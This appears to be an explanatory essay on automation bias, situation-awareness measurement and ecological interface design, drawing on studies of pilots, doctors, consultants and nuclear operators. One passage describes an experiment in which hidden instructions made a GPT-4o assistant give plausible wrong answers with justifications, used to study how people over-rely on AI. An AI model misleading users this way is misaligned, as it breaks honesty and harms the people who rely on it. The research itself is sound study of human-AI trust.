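Professionals make these errors too, although they have more experience than laboratory students to set against a computer's advice. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a simulator study in which airline pilots received a false engine-fire warning while the other engine indications stayed normal. All of them shut the engine down. That may have been prudent, because an airliner can fly on one engine and a real fire is far more dangerous than an unnecessary shutdown. But many of the pilots later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared, which is harder to explain.

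In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists on mammograms that came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

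More experienced radiologists did substantially better, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Only five radiologists were in the most experienced group, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

Large language models add a written argument to the recommendation, and a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis may be harder to resist than a wrong category alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while some of the other group's suggestions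 contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), called for blinded reviewers to score the answers.

The physicians who received flawed advice scored significantly lower. Bhargav Patel reports in his newsletter *AI-Rx* that they averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who did not, and that three of the six cases contained errors. He describes the drop as 14 points, although the averages differ by only 11.6. The larger figure may come from a statistical adjustment.

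Both figures probably understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because each average includes three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the drop on the flawed cases was about 23 points. The physicians were qualified, had recently taken a course that covered the weaknesses of language models, and were free to ignore the advice, but this was not enough to protect them. Because every physician had taken the course and had access to ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

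In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared management consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used the language model GPT-4 with others who worked without AI. They gave both groups a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Solving it required combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved the problem, and those with GPT-4 were on average 19 percentage points less likely to do so. On a set of other tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work, so they had good reasons to use it and no simple way of telling when they shouldn't.

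Both trials used models that were old by 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, but that also lowers p and therefore the benefit of checking. A physician who sees one bad suggestion a month has less reason to be suspicious than one who sees three in an afternoon.

### Cognitive surrender

In a January 2026 preprint, Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School argue that the term "automation bias" is too narrow to describe how people use conversational AI. They propose the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person accepts an AI's answer without evaluating it and stops reasoning about the question. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a problem to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking. In a 2026 article from Wharton Executive Education, Shaw attributes the temptation to surrender partly to the way AI answers confidently on almost any subject.

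They tested the idea with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people answered seven such questions unaided and 238 could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some questions and the obvious but wrong answer, with a short justification, to others. It was wrong about half the time.

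People without the assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it.

The figure of 79.8% makes the assistant look more harmful than it was. People who worked unaided got 54% of the questions wrong, and the assistant's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, so many participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall. People consulted the assistant on 52.8% of those questions, so if its presence made no difference when they didn't ask, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where they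 did, which is still a large effect.

The term "surrender" may also not fit everyone it was applied to. Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, and looked at the questions on which people consulted the assistant and it was wrong. People gave its wrong answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave classified all of these cases as surrender. But a person who read the justification carefully and found it convincing would have given the same answer as a person who copied it without thinking. The experiments mostly record a high rate of commission errors, and they don't show how much reasoning came before each one.

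Their third experiment gives better evidence that effort matters. Some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. Evidently many people could have caught more of the assistant's errors than they ordinarily did, although the paid participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

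People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. None of the experiments recruited participants for their professional expertise, and people solving a logic puzzle have little besides their own reasoning to check the answer against, whereas a doctor can order another blood test.

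Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. In their first experiment, the assistant was wrong half the time, yet people who had access to it got about 51% of the questions right overall, slightly more than people who worked alone.

### People also ignore good advice

When the assistant was right, Shaw and Nave's participants could have answered every question correctly by following its advice, but they got only 71% right. They rarely rejected its correct answers. More often, they got a question wrong because they had not asked the assistant.

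Under-reliance is especially common with alarms, because false alarms are hard to avoid when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 cases, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of normal cases. In 100,000 cases, the alarm will sound for 99 of the 100 faults and for 999 of the 99,900 normal cases. Only 9% of the 1,098 alarms are real, so an operator who ignores one will be right about ten times out of eleven.

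In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many overrides were justified, for instance because the doctor already knew about a drug interaction and was monitoring the patient for it. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of pointless warnings a day may also dismiss an important one.

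False alarms can also make people trust automation less when it is silent. Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work when it doesn't. In a 2007 experiment, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. People whose alarm was prone to false alarms performed worse overall than people whose alarm tended to miss faults.

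People can also turn against an aid after seeing it make mistakes that they would forgive in a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their participants could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or a human. Those who had seen the model forecast were less willing to choose it, even though it had outperformed the human. However, in experiments published by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore in 2019, people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Many of those participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, which may partly explain the different results.

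Doctors may also underuse language models. In a randomised trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it. Part of that gap reflects skill in prompting, because the researchers wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone. But some physicians probably saw a better answer from GPT-4 and kept their own.

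A physician who accepted everything GPT-4 suggested would have done well in Goh's trial and badly in the one in Pakistan. Telling physicians to trust AI more, or less, would therefore help in one situation and hurt in the other. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describe the aim as "trust calibration", or matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the recommendation. To do this, physicians need some indication of which recommendations are likely to be wrong, and a confidently written paragraph seldom provides one.

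## Can situation awareness be measured, and does losing it explain accidents?

Much of the evidence that automation makes people lose track of a system comes from awareness scores. Endsley and Kiris used them to explain slow takeovers, and the dispute over nuclear operators was partly about whether Jamieson and Skraaning had asked the right questions. Buyers of new equipment commonly require it to maintain or improve its operators' awareness, but testers have no single standard way to measure that awareness, according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023).

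### Stopping the task to ask questions

Endsley's method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), freezes a simulation at moments the operator can't predict. The screens go blank, and the operator answers questions about what was happening. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulation's actual state.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used freezes of this kind with 31 people. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) Participants spent 24 minutes on a simplified flying task designed by NASA, part of which involved moving fuel between tanks by switching pumps on and off. The experimenters froze the task 12 times and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time, six for each of Endsley's three levels. Their examples were about the fuel system:

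| Level | Question | What the participant has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is this pump switched on? | The pump's current state |
| Comprehension | Is the fuel level in this tank going up? | The state of every pump that affects the tank, and what they do together |
| Projection | Will this tank fall below its lower limit in the next 30 seconds? | Where the level is now and how quickly it is changing |

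Participants averaged 4.87 correct answers out of six, where guessing would give three.

Researchers can rarely use SAGAT outside a simulator, because nobody can freeze a real flight. SAGAT can also underrate operators who look up information such as the fuel level instead of memorising it, because the screen is blank when they answer. Mica Endsley found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which suggests that this isn't a large problem. None of the 11 studies she found on the effects of the freezes showed that they hurt performance or added to workload. But a question about a pump may lead a participant to start watching that pump, and unchanged performance doesn't rule this out.

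The experimenter also decides what counts as awareness. In the 1994 proceedings edited by Gilson and colleagues, Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, questioned scoring people against the experimenter's own picture of a situation. Even "altitude" can mean height above the ground or height above sea level. Most of the questions are about the state of the system, and few are about what the operator could do.

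### Asking during the task, or afterwards

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Frank Durso and colleagues introduced in 1998, leaves the task running and the screens on. The experimenter asks one question at a time and records whether the answer is right and how long the operator takes to give it. An operator who hasn't memorised an altitude but knows where to find it will answer quickly, and so gets credit for knowledge that SAGAT may miss.

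A slow answer is ambiguous, though, because the operator may be busy. Operators can also put off a question until they have time, so SPAM can miss the moments when they are most overloaded. Six of 15 studies that checked for side effects found that SPAM hurt performance or added to workload.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), developed by R. M. Taylor, asks operators to rate themselves, usually after the task. In its short form they give three ratings from 1 to 7, for how demanding the situation was, how much attention they had available (the "supply") and how well they understood what was going on. The score is

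SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

SART partly measures workload, because its scores fall as the rated demand on attention rises. Suppose two pilots both rate their understanding at 5 and their supply of attention at 4. The first had a quiet flight and rates demand at 2, so she scores 5 − (2 − 4) = 7. The second had a hectic flight and rates demand at 6, so he scores 5 − (6 − 4) = 3, although he understood the situation equally well.

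SART also can't detect a mistake that the operator doesn't know about. The officers of the Royal Majesty would probably have rated their understanding highly ten minutes before the ship hit the shoal.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 earlier reviews, recommends SAGAT as the best current method. Nearly all the supporting evidence comes from two reviews by Endsley, who invented SAGAT. In the larger one, covering 243 studies, SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected in 94% of the studies that used it properly, compared with 64% for SPAM. This comparison assumes the researchers' expectations were correct. If a new display made no difference to awareness, the measure that found no difference was the better one.

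### Do the scores predict performance?

If awareness matters, people who score higher on it should generally do their jobs better. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) at the US Army Research Laboratory collected 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. If both scores follow a bell curve, a person in the top half for awareness has about a 58% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

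Correlations vary widely around the average. A single one could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60, so an awareness score may be quite informative in one study and useless in another. The team warned that training or displays that raise awareness may not improve performance much.

Endsley had reported a stronger relationship, with correlations averaging about 0.46. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) re-examined 38 of the papers she had used. These contained 241 correlations, but Endsley had averaged only those that were statistically significant or nearly so, which left out about half. The average of all 241 was 0.29.

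Her method made a high average almost certain. The typical study had 24 participants, and with so few people a correlation must reach about 0.27 to count as even nearly significant, so weaker results could never enter the average. Endsley also gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was significant. The typical paper reported three. If the true correlation is 0.29, each test has a 41% chance of reaching significance, and the chance that at least one of three independent tests does so is

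1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

Most papers would therefore get full marks even though most individual tests fail.

Endsley selected results because, as she rightly argued, not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. Knowing the fuel level, for example, won't help anyone keep a target centred on a screen. But researchers have to decide what is relevant by studying the task, before they see the correlations. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers left out the details of 139 further results, typically non-significant ones. A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 265 results of various kinds from 87 studies and also found a moderate link with performance.

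A weak correlation doesn't prove that awareness is unimportant, because unreliable measurement also weakens correlations:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the awareness score × reliability of the performance score)

If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.26 would imply a true correlation of 0.52. Reliabilities that low are plausible, since SAGAT's was between 0.37 and 0.72 in one study of nursing students.

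A weak correlation between awareness and performance may also have other causes. In *Situation Awareness*, Wickens (2015) distinguishes awareness from decision and action, and a pilot who sees trouble coming can still choose a bad response. More awareness may also help less once a person already has enough. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found this pattern among fighter pilots in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, and an ordinary correlation understates a curved relationship like this.

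These points support the concept of situation awareness better than they support the scores used to measure it. A designer comparing two displays can judge awareness only by a noisy score, so it would be unwise to choose the higher-scoring display without checking whether people perform better with it.

### Can sensors detect awareness?

If sensors could measure awareness without interrupting anyone, researchers could study it on real flights, and a machine could respond when its supervisor's attention drifted. Eye trackers are the most common sensors used for this, but they mainly show where a person is looking, and the person may not take in what they look at. One of the reviews covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness* found ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four of them found a significant correlation.

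Smith and colleagues used six kinds of sensor to record participants' brain activity (in two ways), eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. They then trained statistical models to predict the awareness scores from these recordings. They judged the models by Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score. Their best model using all six sensors reached 0.41 for total awareness, so its typical error was about 23% smaller than the error from guessing the average. Their simpler model was worst at predicting the comprehension level of awareness, where it did no better than guessing the average.

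The model might do worse with new people. The team held back a fifth of the data for testing, but every participant also appeared in the training data, so the model may partly have learned which participants were generally good at the task. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, so the test scores overlapped with the training scores. Smith and colleagues accept that the predictions may not yet be accurate enough to use during real work.

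*Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which Mica Endsley co-authored, used the same NASA task. Electrical activity at the back of the head predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers controlled for workload, task difficulty and performance. Blood oxygen in the brain, measured with infrared light, didn't correlate with the scores.

They also found that people who only monitored the automation scored about half as high on SAGAT as people who did the task themselves. This result doesn't depend on the sensors, and it supports the claim that watching reduces awareness. From brain activity alone, they could tell monitoring trials from active ones with 76% accuracy, but that may be barely better than guessing. The experiment had three active conditions and one monitoring condition, so if all four counted equally, always guessing "active" would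 be right 75% of the time.

### Does "lost situation awareness" explain an accident?

Accident analysts have used the concept freely. In *Situation Awareness and Team Performance*, Salas, Prince and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps in which the reviewers named a lack of situation awareness as the leading cause. In *Staying in the Zone*, Roberts, Flin and Cleland (2014) describe a similar study of offshore drilling, in which analysts classified 67% of awareness errors as failures of perception, 20% as failures of comprehension and 13.3% as failures of projection.

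These are inferences rather than measurements, because nobody had questioned the drillers before the accidents. The analysts knew what had gone wrong and worked back to what the drillers must have failed to notice or understand. If the only evidence that a driller had lost awareness is that he missed a rising pressure reading, lost awareness can't explain why he missed it.

The psychologist John Flach objected early on, in *Situation Awareness* (1995), that researchers were treating awareness as the cause of itself. He accepted the term as a description of something worth studying, but as a causal explanation he called it "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer".

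In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism to complacency and other popular terms, which they called folk models. They argued that such terms replace one label with another and that no evidence could prove them wrong. *Broken components versus broken systems*, by Salmon, Walker and Stanton, repeats an example from a later article by Dekker, in which an operator is said to have lost awareness because he was complacent, and to have been complacent because he lost awareness. Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring complacency separately from its outcome. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did so by counting how many readings people checked, before the researchers knew who would accept a wrong diagnosis. An accident report that infers complacency from the crash is still circular because it has no such separate measure.

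Dekker's other objection concerns hindsight. He imagines a lawyer asking a doctor whose patient has died whether she was aware that the same combination of drugs had caused the patient problems 18 years earlier, in another state. She was not. This sounds damning because the patient's death has shown that the fact mattered, but before the death it may have been one of hundreds of facts in the patient's history. To judge the doctor fairly, the court would have to ask what she had reason to look for at the time.

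### The replies

In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and his co-authors, citing a large body of experiments and arguing that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance, through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They also rejected the charge that the concept can't be proved wrong. Endsley reviewed the criticisms in her 2015 paper *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* and concluded that they rested on misreadings of her model.

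The defenders are right that experiments can test the theory. In a simulator, researchers can predict that more automation will lower awareness scores and find that it doesn't, as Jamieson and Skraaning did with nuclear operators. Wickens and colleagues' objection to the questions in that study was reasonable, but the theory is never at much risk of being refuted unless the two sides agree on the questions before seeing the result.

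The replies give less support for using the term in accident reports. SAGAT can measure a pilot's awareness in a simulator, but those measurements don't show what a different pilot knew before a crash.

### When the concept explains something

"Lost awareness" can explain an outcome when someone has measured awareness separately, before the outcome, by asking people about facts chosen in advance. People who had the awareness must also have done better than comparable people who didn't. Otherwise, losing it may have made no difference.

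In the NASA task, an experimenter could freeze the simulation a minute before a tank runs low and ask participants whether it is about to. If those who answer wrongly are slower to switch on a pump than equally busy and equally skilled participants who answer correctly, poor projection is a plausible explanation. If both groups are equally slow, that explanation fails. An experimenter who instead calls people unaware because they let the tank run low has no separate measure of awareness, and so cannot use it to explain the failure.

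Accident investigators can't run this test, but they can look for causes they can check. In June 2007 a truck and a passenger train collided at a level crossing near Kerang in Australia, killing 11 people on the train. Official investigators couldn't determine why the truck driver hadn't responded to the warning lights in time. Prosecutors charged him with culpable driving, but a jury acquitted him. Salmon and colleagues point out that he had driven the route once a week for seven years without meeting a train, and that physical features at the crossing hid the train from view.

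Saying that the driver lost awareness of the train only restates that he didn't notice it. An explanation would be that hundreds of trips had taught him not to expect one, and researchers could test this by comparing where regular and first-time drivers look as they approach the crossing. Salmon and colleagues say instead that the whole system lost awareness. That claim is just as circular on its own, but they also identify specific failures, including near misses at the crossing that people had not communicated across the rail system.

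Investigators sometimes have records of what people believed before an accident. The positions on the Royal Majesty's chart showed that its officers thought they were on course, so the NTSB didn't have to infer this from the grounding. Their false belief explains why they kept heading for the shoal, but the NTSB still had to look at the ship's equipment and the officers' training to explain the belief.

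## Should a display show the system's state or what the operator can do?

The questions in awareness tests are mostly about the state of a system. Most instruments show only raw state, meaning the measured values of the system's variables, and not how those values bear on goals or possible actions. One school of display designers argues that operators would do better if displays started from what the operator can do.

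### Two wrong readings, one correction

Mulder, Borst and van Paassen, in *Designing for Situation Awareness*, describe an aircraft approaching a runway slightly too high and slightly too slow. Suppose it is flying at 130 knots instead of 140 and is about 36 metres above its path. A pilot who corrects the two errors one at a time might add thrust to regain speed. The aircraft would then be at the right speed but still too high, with too much energy for the landing.

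An aircraft has energy from both its height and its speed. For each kilogram of its mass,

energy = g × h + v² / 2

where g is 9.81 m/s², h is the height in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. In those units, 140 knots is 72.02 and 130 knots is 66.88, so the missing speed is worth

(72.02² − 66.88²) / 2 ≈ 357 joules per kilogram

The extra height is worth 9.81 × 36.4, which is also about 357. The aircraft therefore has the right amount of energy, but too much of it is in height. If the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft trades height for speed and both errors shrink together. (This ignores drag, which changes a little on the way down.)

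With errors of matching size, there are four combinations:

| The aircraft is | Total energy | Main correction |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and high | About right | Lower the nose |
| Fast and low | About right | Raise the nose |
| Slow and low | Too little | Add thrust |
| Fast and high | Too much | Reduce thrust or add drag |

The same 130 knots calls for a different action depending on the height, and neither the airspeed indicator nor the altimeter shows which.

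If an experimenter froze the simulator and asked for the speed and height, the pilot could answer both questions correctly without having noticed that lowering the nose would fix both errors. Mulder and colleagues hold the experimenter partly responsible, since the experimenter has to understand the situation well enough to ask the right question. Trained pilots learn to trade height for speed, so the example is better evidence that a test can miss this understanding than that pilots lack it.

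### What Gibson meant by an affordance

Regaining speed by lowering the nose is an affordance. The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) for what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A surface affords standing if it is level, flat, large enough and rigid. A physicist could measure each of these properties, but whether they are enough for support depends on the animal. A pond will hold up a water bug but not a horse. A seat has to be about knee-high, which is lower for a child than for an adult.

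An affordance stays the same whether or not a person needs it or perceives it correctly. A postbox affords posting letters even when someone has none to post. A closed glass door doesn't afford walking through, even though people sometimes mistake it for an open doorway and walk into it.

Gibson also made the stronger claim that people see affordances directly, without first seeing an object's qualities and then inferring its uses. Researchers still disagree about this, according to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*. Display designers don't need the claim to be true. If a pilot can tell at a glance that a runway is within reach, it makes little practical difference whether the pilot perceives this directly or infers it very quickly.

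### Norman's perceived affordances

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, popularised the word "affordance" among designers with his 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, and later objected to how they used it. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, explained that he had meant "perceived affordances", the actions a user believes are possible.

A person can click anywhere on a screen, so drawing a button there does not change what they can do, though designers would say they had added an affordance. The drawing shows that a click in that spot will do something, and people understand it because they have learned a convention. Locking the mouse button everywhere else on the screen would change what the user can do.

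What people can do may differ from what they think they can do. *Affordances in Activity Theory and Cognitive Systems Engineering* (Albrechtsen, Andersen and colleagues, 2001) recounts how William Gaver named these mismatches in 1991. An affordance is hidden if the action is possible but nothing in the interface reveals it. In a control room, for example, a backup valve could stop a leak, but nothing on the panel connects it with the leak. An affordance is false if the interface suggests an action that isn't possible, as when a "close valve" button still looks active after the valve's motor has lost power.

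Norman wrote that designers care more about which actions users perceive to be possible than about which really are. That priority is sensible for a website, where a person who clicks on the wrong thing can try again. A power station operator may not have time for a second try, so the display has to represent the plant accurately as well as be easy to understand.

### One indicator for each sensor

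Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, applied Gibson's ideas to control rooms, where engineers had traditionally given every sensor its own indicator. They compared such an indicator to a ruler. To find the area of a triangle with a ruler, a person has to know the formula and do the calculation. A polar planimeter, which has an arm that the user runs around the outline of a shape, gives the area directly.

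Vicente and Rasmussen ask the reader to imagine tying shoelaces without seeing or touching the shoe, by typing commands to two robotic arms while watching 15 meters. The meters show the three-dimensional position of each lace, each arm and the shoe. All the readings may be accurate, but the job is now much harder, and it would be difficult even to tell that a lace had snapped. They admit that they are exaggerating. Running a power station would be hard with any display, but they complain that the display adds to the difficulty.

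An engine failure in a light aircraft is a more realistic case. Suppose the aircraft is 3,000 feet above the ground and glides at 65 knots, moving nine feet forward for each foot it descends. It will reach the ground in about four minutes. In still air it could glide about 4.4 nautical miles, but in a 20-knot wind it can glide about 3.1 miles upwind or 5.8 downwind.

The pilot therefore cannot reach an airport 4 miles upwind but can reach one 5 miles downwind. Even if the instruments show the height, position and wind correctly, a pilot who heads for the nearest airport will come down short of the runway. To avoid this, she has to combine the readings with what she knows about the aircraft, work out which runways she can reach, and compare them, all while flying the aircraft. She may also want to try restarting the engine. A display that shaded the ground within reach would do most of the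 arithmetic for her.

Vicente and Rasmussen argue that single indicators are least useful to operators during faults, when they may need a quantity that no sensor measures and that they can't derive from the available readings. Showing the same readings on a computer screen doesn't solve this problem.

According to Mulder and colleagues, airliner cockpits of the 1960s displayed nearly everything that could be measured, and crews struggled to combine the information. Designers concluded that the task was too hard for people and moved much of the thinking into computers. The computers issued warnings or recommended solutions, which left pilots asking why the computer had recommended something and what would happen if they did something else.

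Another remedy is to show the pilot affordances, the actions available to her. The computer works out what is possible, and she still compares the possibilities and chooses. That should involve her more than approving a recommendation does, which matters if passive processing slows people down when they have to take over. Vicente and Rasmussen's method, ecological interface design, is a way of building displays that make a system's constraints and the possible actions directly visible.

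### The light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The plant had installed this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

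The case doesn't clearly support displaying affordances, because the operators also lacked an accurate reading of the valve's state. An indicator connected to the valve itself might have been enough, since they had a backup valve and eventually stopped the leak by closing it.

But there were other signs of the leak. BTW Media, an online news outlet, lists an unusually hot drain pipe, falling pressure in the cooling system, rising radiation in the containment building and a sump filling with water. No display combined these signs. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind. The operators had evidence of a leak but had to piece it together themselves, which supports Vicente and Rasmussen's complaint better than the light does.

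The operators also read one gauge correctly but misunderstood what it meant. The pressurizer is a tank that keeps the system's pressure steady, and their training had taught them never to let it fill completely with water. The gauge showed its water level rising, which would normally mean the system had plenty of water. But water was boiling elsewhere in the system, so the level could rise while the system as a whole ran short. No instrument showed how much water covered the reactor's core. The operators cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and for long periods much of the core was uncovered.

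The President's Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had left the cooling water supply alone. It still rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause, noting that the operators had never had specific training in the dangers of boiling in the core.

An accurate valve light would not have corrected this misunderstanding of the pressurizer, though it might have kept the misunderstanding from causing harm. The operators needed to know the balance of water entering and leaving the system, and how that balance affected their goal of keeping the core covered.

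A display of possible actions might have helped, but it could also have made things worse. Its designers might well have shared the assumptions behind the training and listed "reduce the emergency water supply" as the way to protect the pressurizer. The operators would then have made the same mistake while following the display.

### What the raw values are for

If the display that shades the ground within gliding distance is given the wrong position or height for the aircraft, the shaded area will be wrong but look just as convincing. On the Royal Majesty, a display of safe courses calculated from the failed GPS would have shown open water all the way to the shoal. Only an independent reading, such as the one from Loran-C, could have exposed the error.

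The relationships between readings can reveal a fault, but the operator still needs the individual values to locate it. Suppose 10 litres of water flow into a tank each second and 6 flow out. The tank should be gaining 4 litres a second. If it is losing 1 instead, 5 litres a second are unaccounted for, and either the tank is leaking or one of the flow meters may be wrong. A display that only offered "increase the inflow" would hide these possibilities, and an operator who did so might flood the room.

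Diagnosis can also require information that the designer left out of the display. Vicente and Rasmussen accept this, and adapt a remark of Gibson's about instruments: "You have to trust the designer." In their shoelace example, the tension in each lace would reveal a break, but none of the 15 meters shows tension because nobody thought it would matter.

They answer that some constraints hold whatever goes wrong. Water and energy are conserved, so a display based on conservation laws will still be informative during a fault that nobody foresaw. The plant's original design also limits which means of control are available. This argument works well for a reactor or a water system, where physical laws govern most of what matters. It helps less when the designer has left out a whole part of the situation. Mulder and colleagues point out that cockpit automation may take account of other aircraft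 and ignore the terrain. A display built on the same basis could show a heading as safe because it is clear of traffic, even though it leads into a mountain.

Vicente and Rasmussen also suspect that making a display easier to read may make it less useful for solving problems. If so, they would give up some ease of reading, because operators need the most help when something unfamiliar happens. Ecological displays aren't necessarily simple anyway. Mulder and colleagues say the belief that they quickly turn novices into experts is a misconception, because the displays are as complex as the work they represent and are meant for people who already know that work well.

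### Do offered actions steer people?

A list of possible actions can influence people even if it recommends none of them. An operator in a hurry may assume that anything missing from the list is impossible and anything on it is acceptable. In Skitka's study, students often followed a computer's wrong instructions even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. A list is less forceful than an instruction, so its effect may be smaller, but it probably still has some.

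The form of the display probably matters a good deal. A map of the ground within gliding distance leaves the pilot to choose among runways, fields and roads. A list of three airports, closest first, omits the fields and roads and is nearly a recommendation to choose the first airport.

Vicente and Rasmussen criticise displays designed around a single correct sequence of steps, because these can hinder an operator who prefers another method or faces a fault that the sequence doesn't fit. Their alternative shows the constraints and lets the operator choose the steps.

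Gibson's definition of affordances includes harmful possibilities as well as useful ones. The edge of a cliff affords both walking along it and falling off. A display that shows only useful actions therefore leaves out part of what an operator needs to know. It should also show the gliding pilot how close she is to stalling and how much height she will lose in a turn, since an option that was safe a minute ago may no longer be.

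### Where the two schools differ

Mica Endsley's approach to design doesn't call for raw state either. She advises designers to organise information around the operator's goals and to present its meaning directly, so that people don't have to calculate it. A designer following her advice would also want to show the landing pilot something better than two separate errors, and might arrive at a display of energy too. It is therefore unfair to contrast Endsley with Gibson as if she wanted to display only data and he wanted to display actions.

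The two schools differ mainly in where the designer starts. In Endsley's method, the designer asks experienced operators about their goals, the decisions they make and the information they need. Ecological designers start with the system, including the physical laws it obeys and the means of controlling it. Mulder and colleagues say that most researchers ask what the operator is aware of, while they ask "what is the situation?"

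Design starts with the system because operators can be wrong about it. Hoff and Hauser (2008), in *Applying a Cognitive Engineering Approach to Interface Design of Energy Management Systems*, quote Vicente's warning that a designer who relies on operators' mental models will probably build any mistakes in them into the display. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators would probably have told an interviewer that one goal was not to fill the pressurizer. A designer might then have given them an excellent display of how close it was to full. A designer who began with the conservation of water would have been more likely to ask how much water was left in the whole system.

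Engineers who start with the system also leave things out. Experienced operators may know that a sensor sticks in cold weather or that a valve closes more slowly than the manual says, and a designer could not derive either fact from the laws of physics. A careful designer would do both analyses and treat any disagreement between them as a warning.

The dispute over whether people need mental models matters less when choosing a display. An operator at Three Mile Island could have used a display of the total water whether he perceived its meaning directly or worked it out.

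### Actions first, with the state in view

The defensible claim is that a display should show the possible actions and their limits most prominently, and keep the underlying state available. For example, a pilot who wonders why a runway has dropped out of the shaded area should be able to see the height, wind and glide performance used in the calculation without searching through menus.

Hoff and Hauser's design for the control of power grids shows how such layers might fit together. The top layer summarises the grid in nine aspects, such as voltage and the load on its lines, and shows which have gone outside their limits. A middle layer explains each aspect, and detailed diagrams of individual devices remain underneath. This helps an operator find the trouble among hundreds of readings, but the top layer mostly shows how far the grid is from its desired state and would need a further step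 to show what the operator could do about it. Hoff and Hauser had not tested their design against ordinary displays, and experiments would be needed to show whether layers of this kind improve performance.

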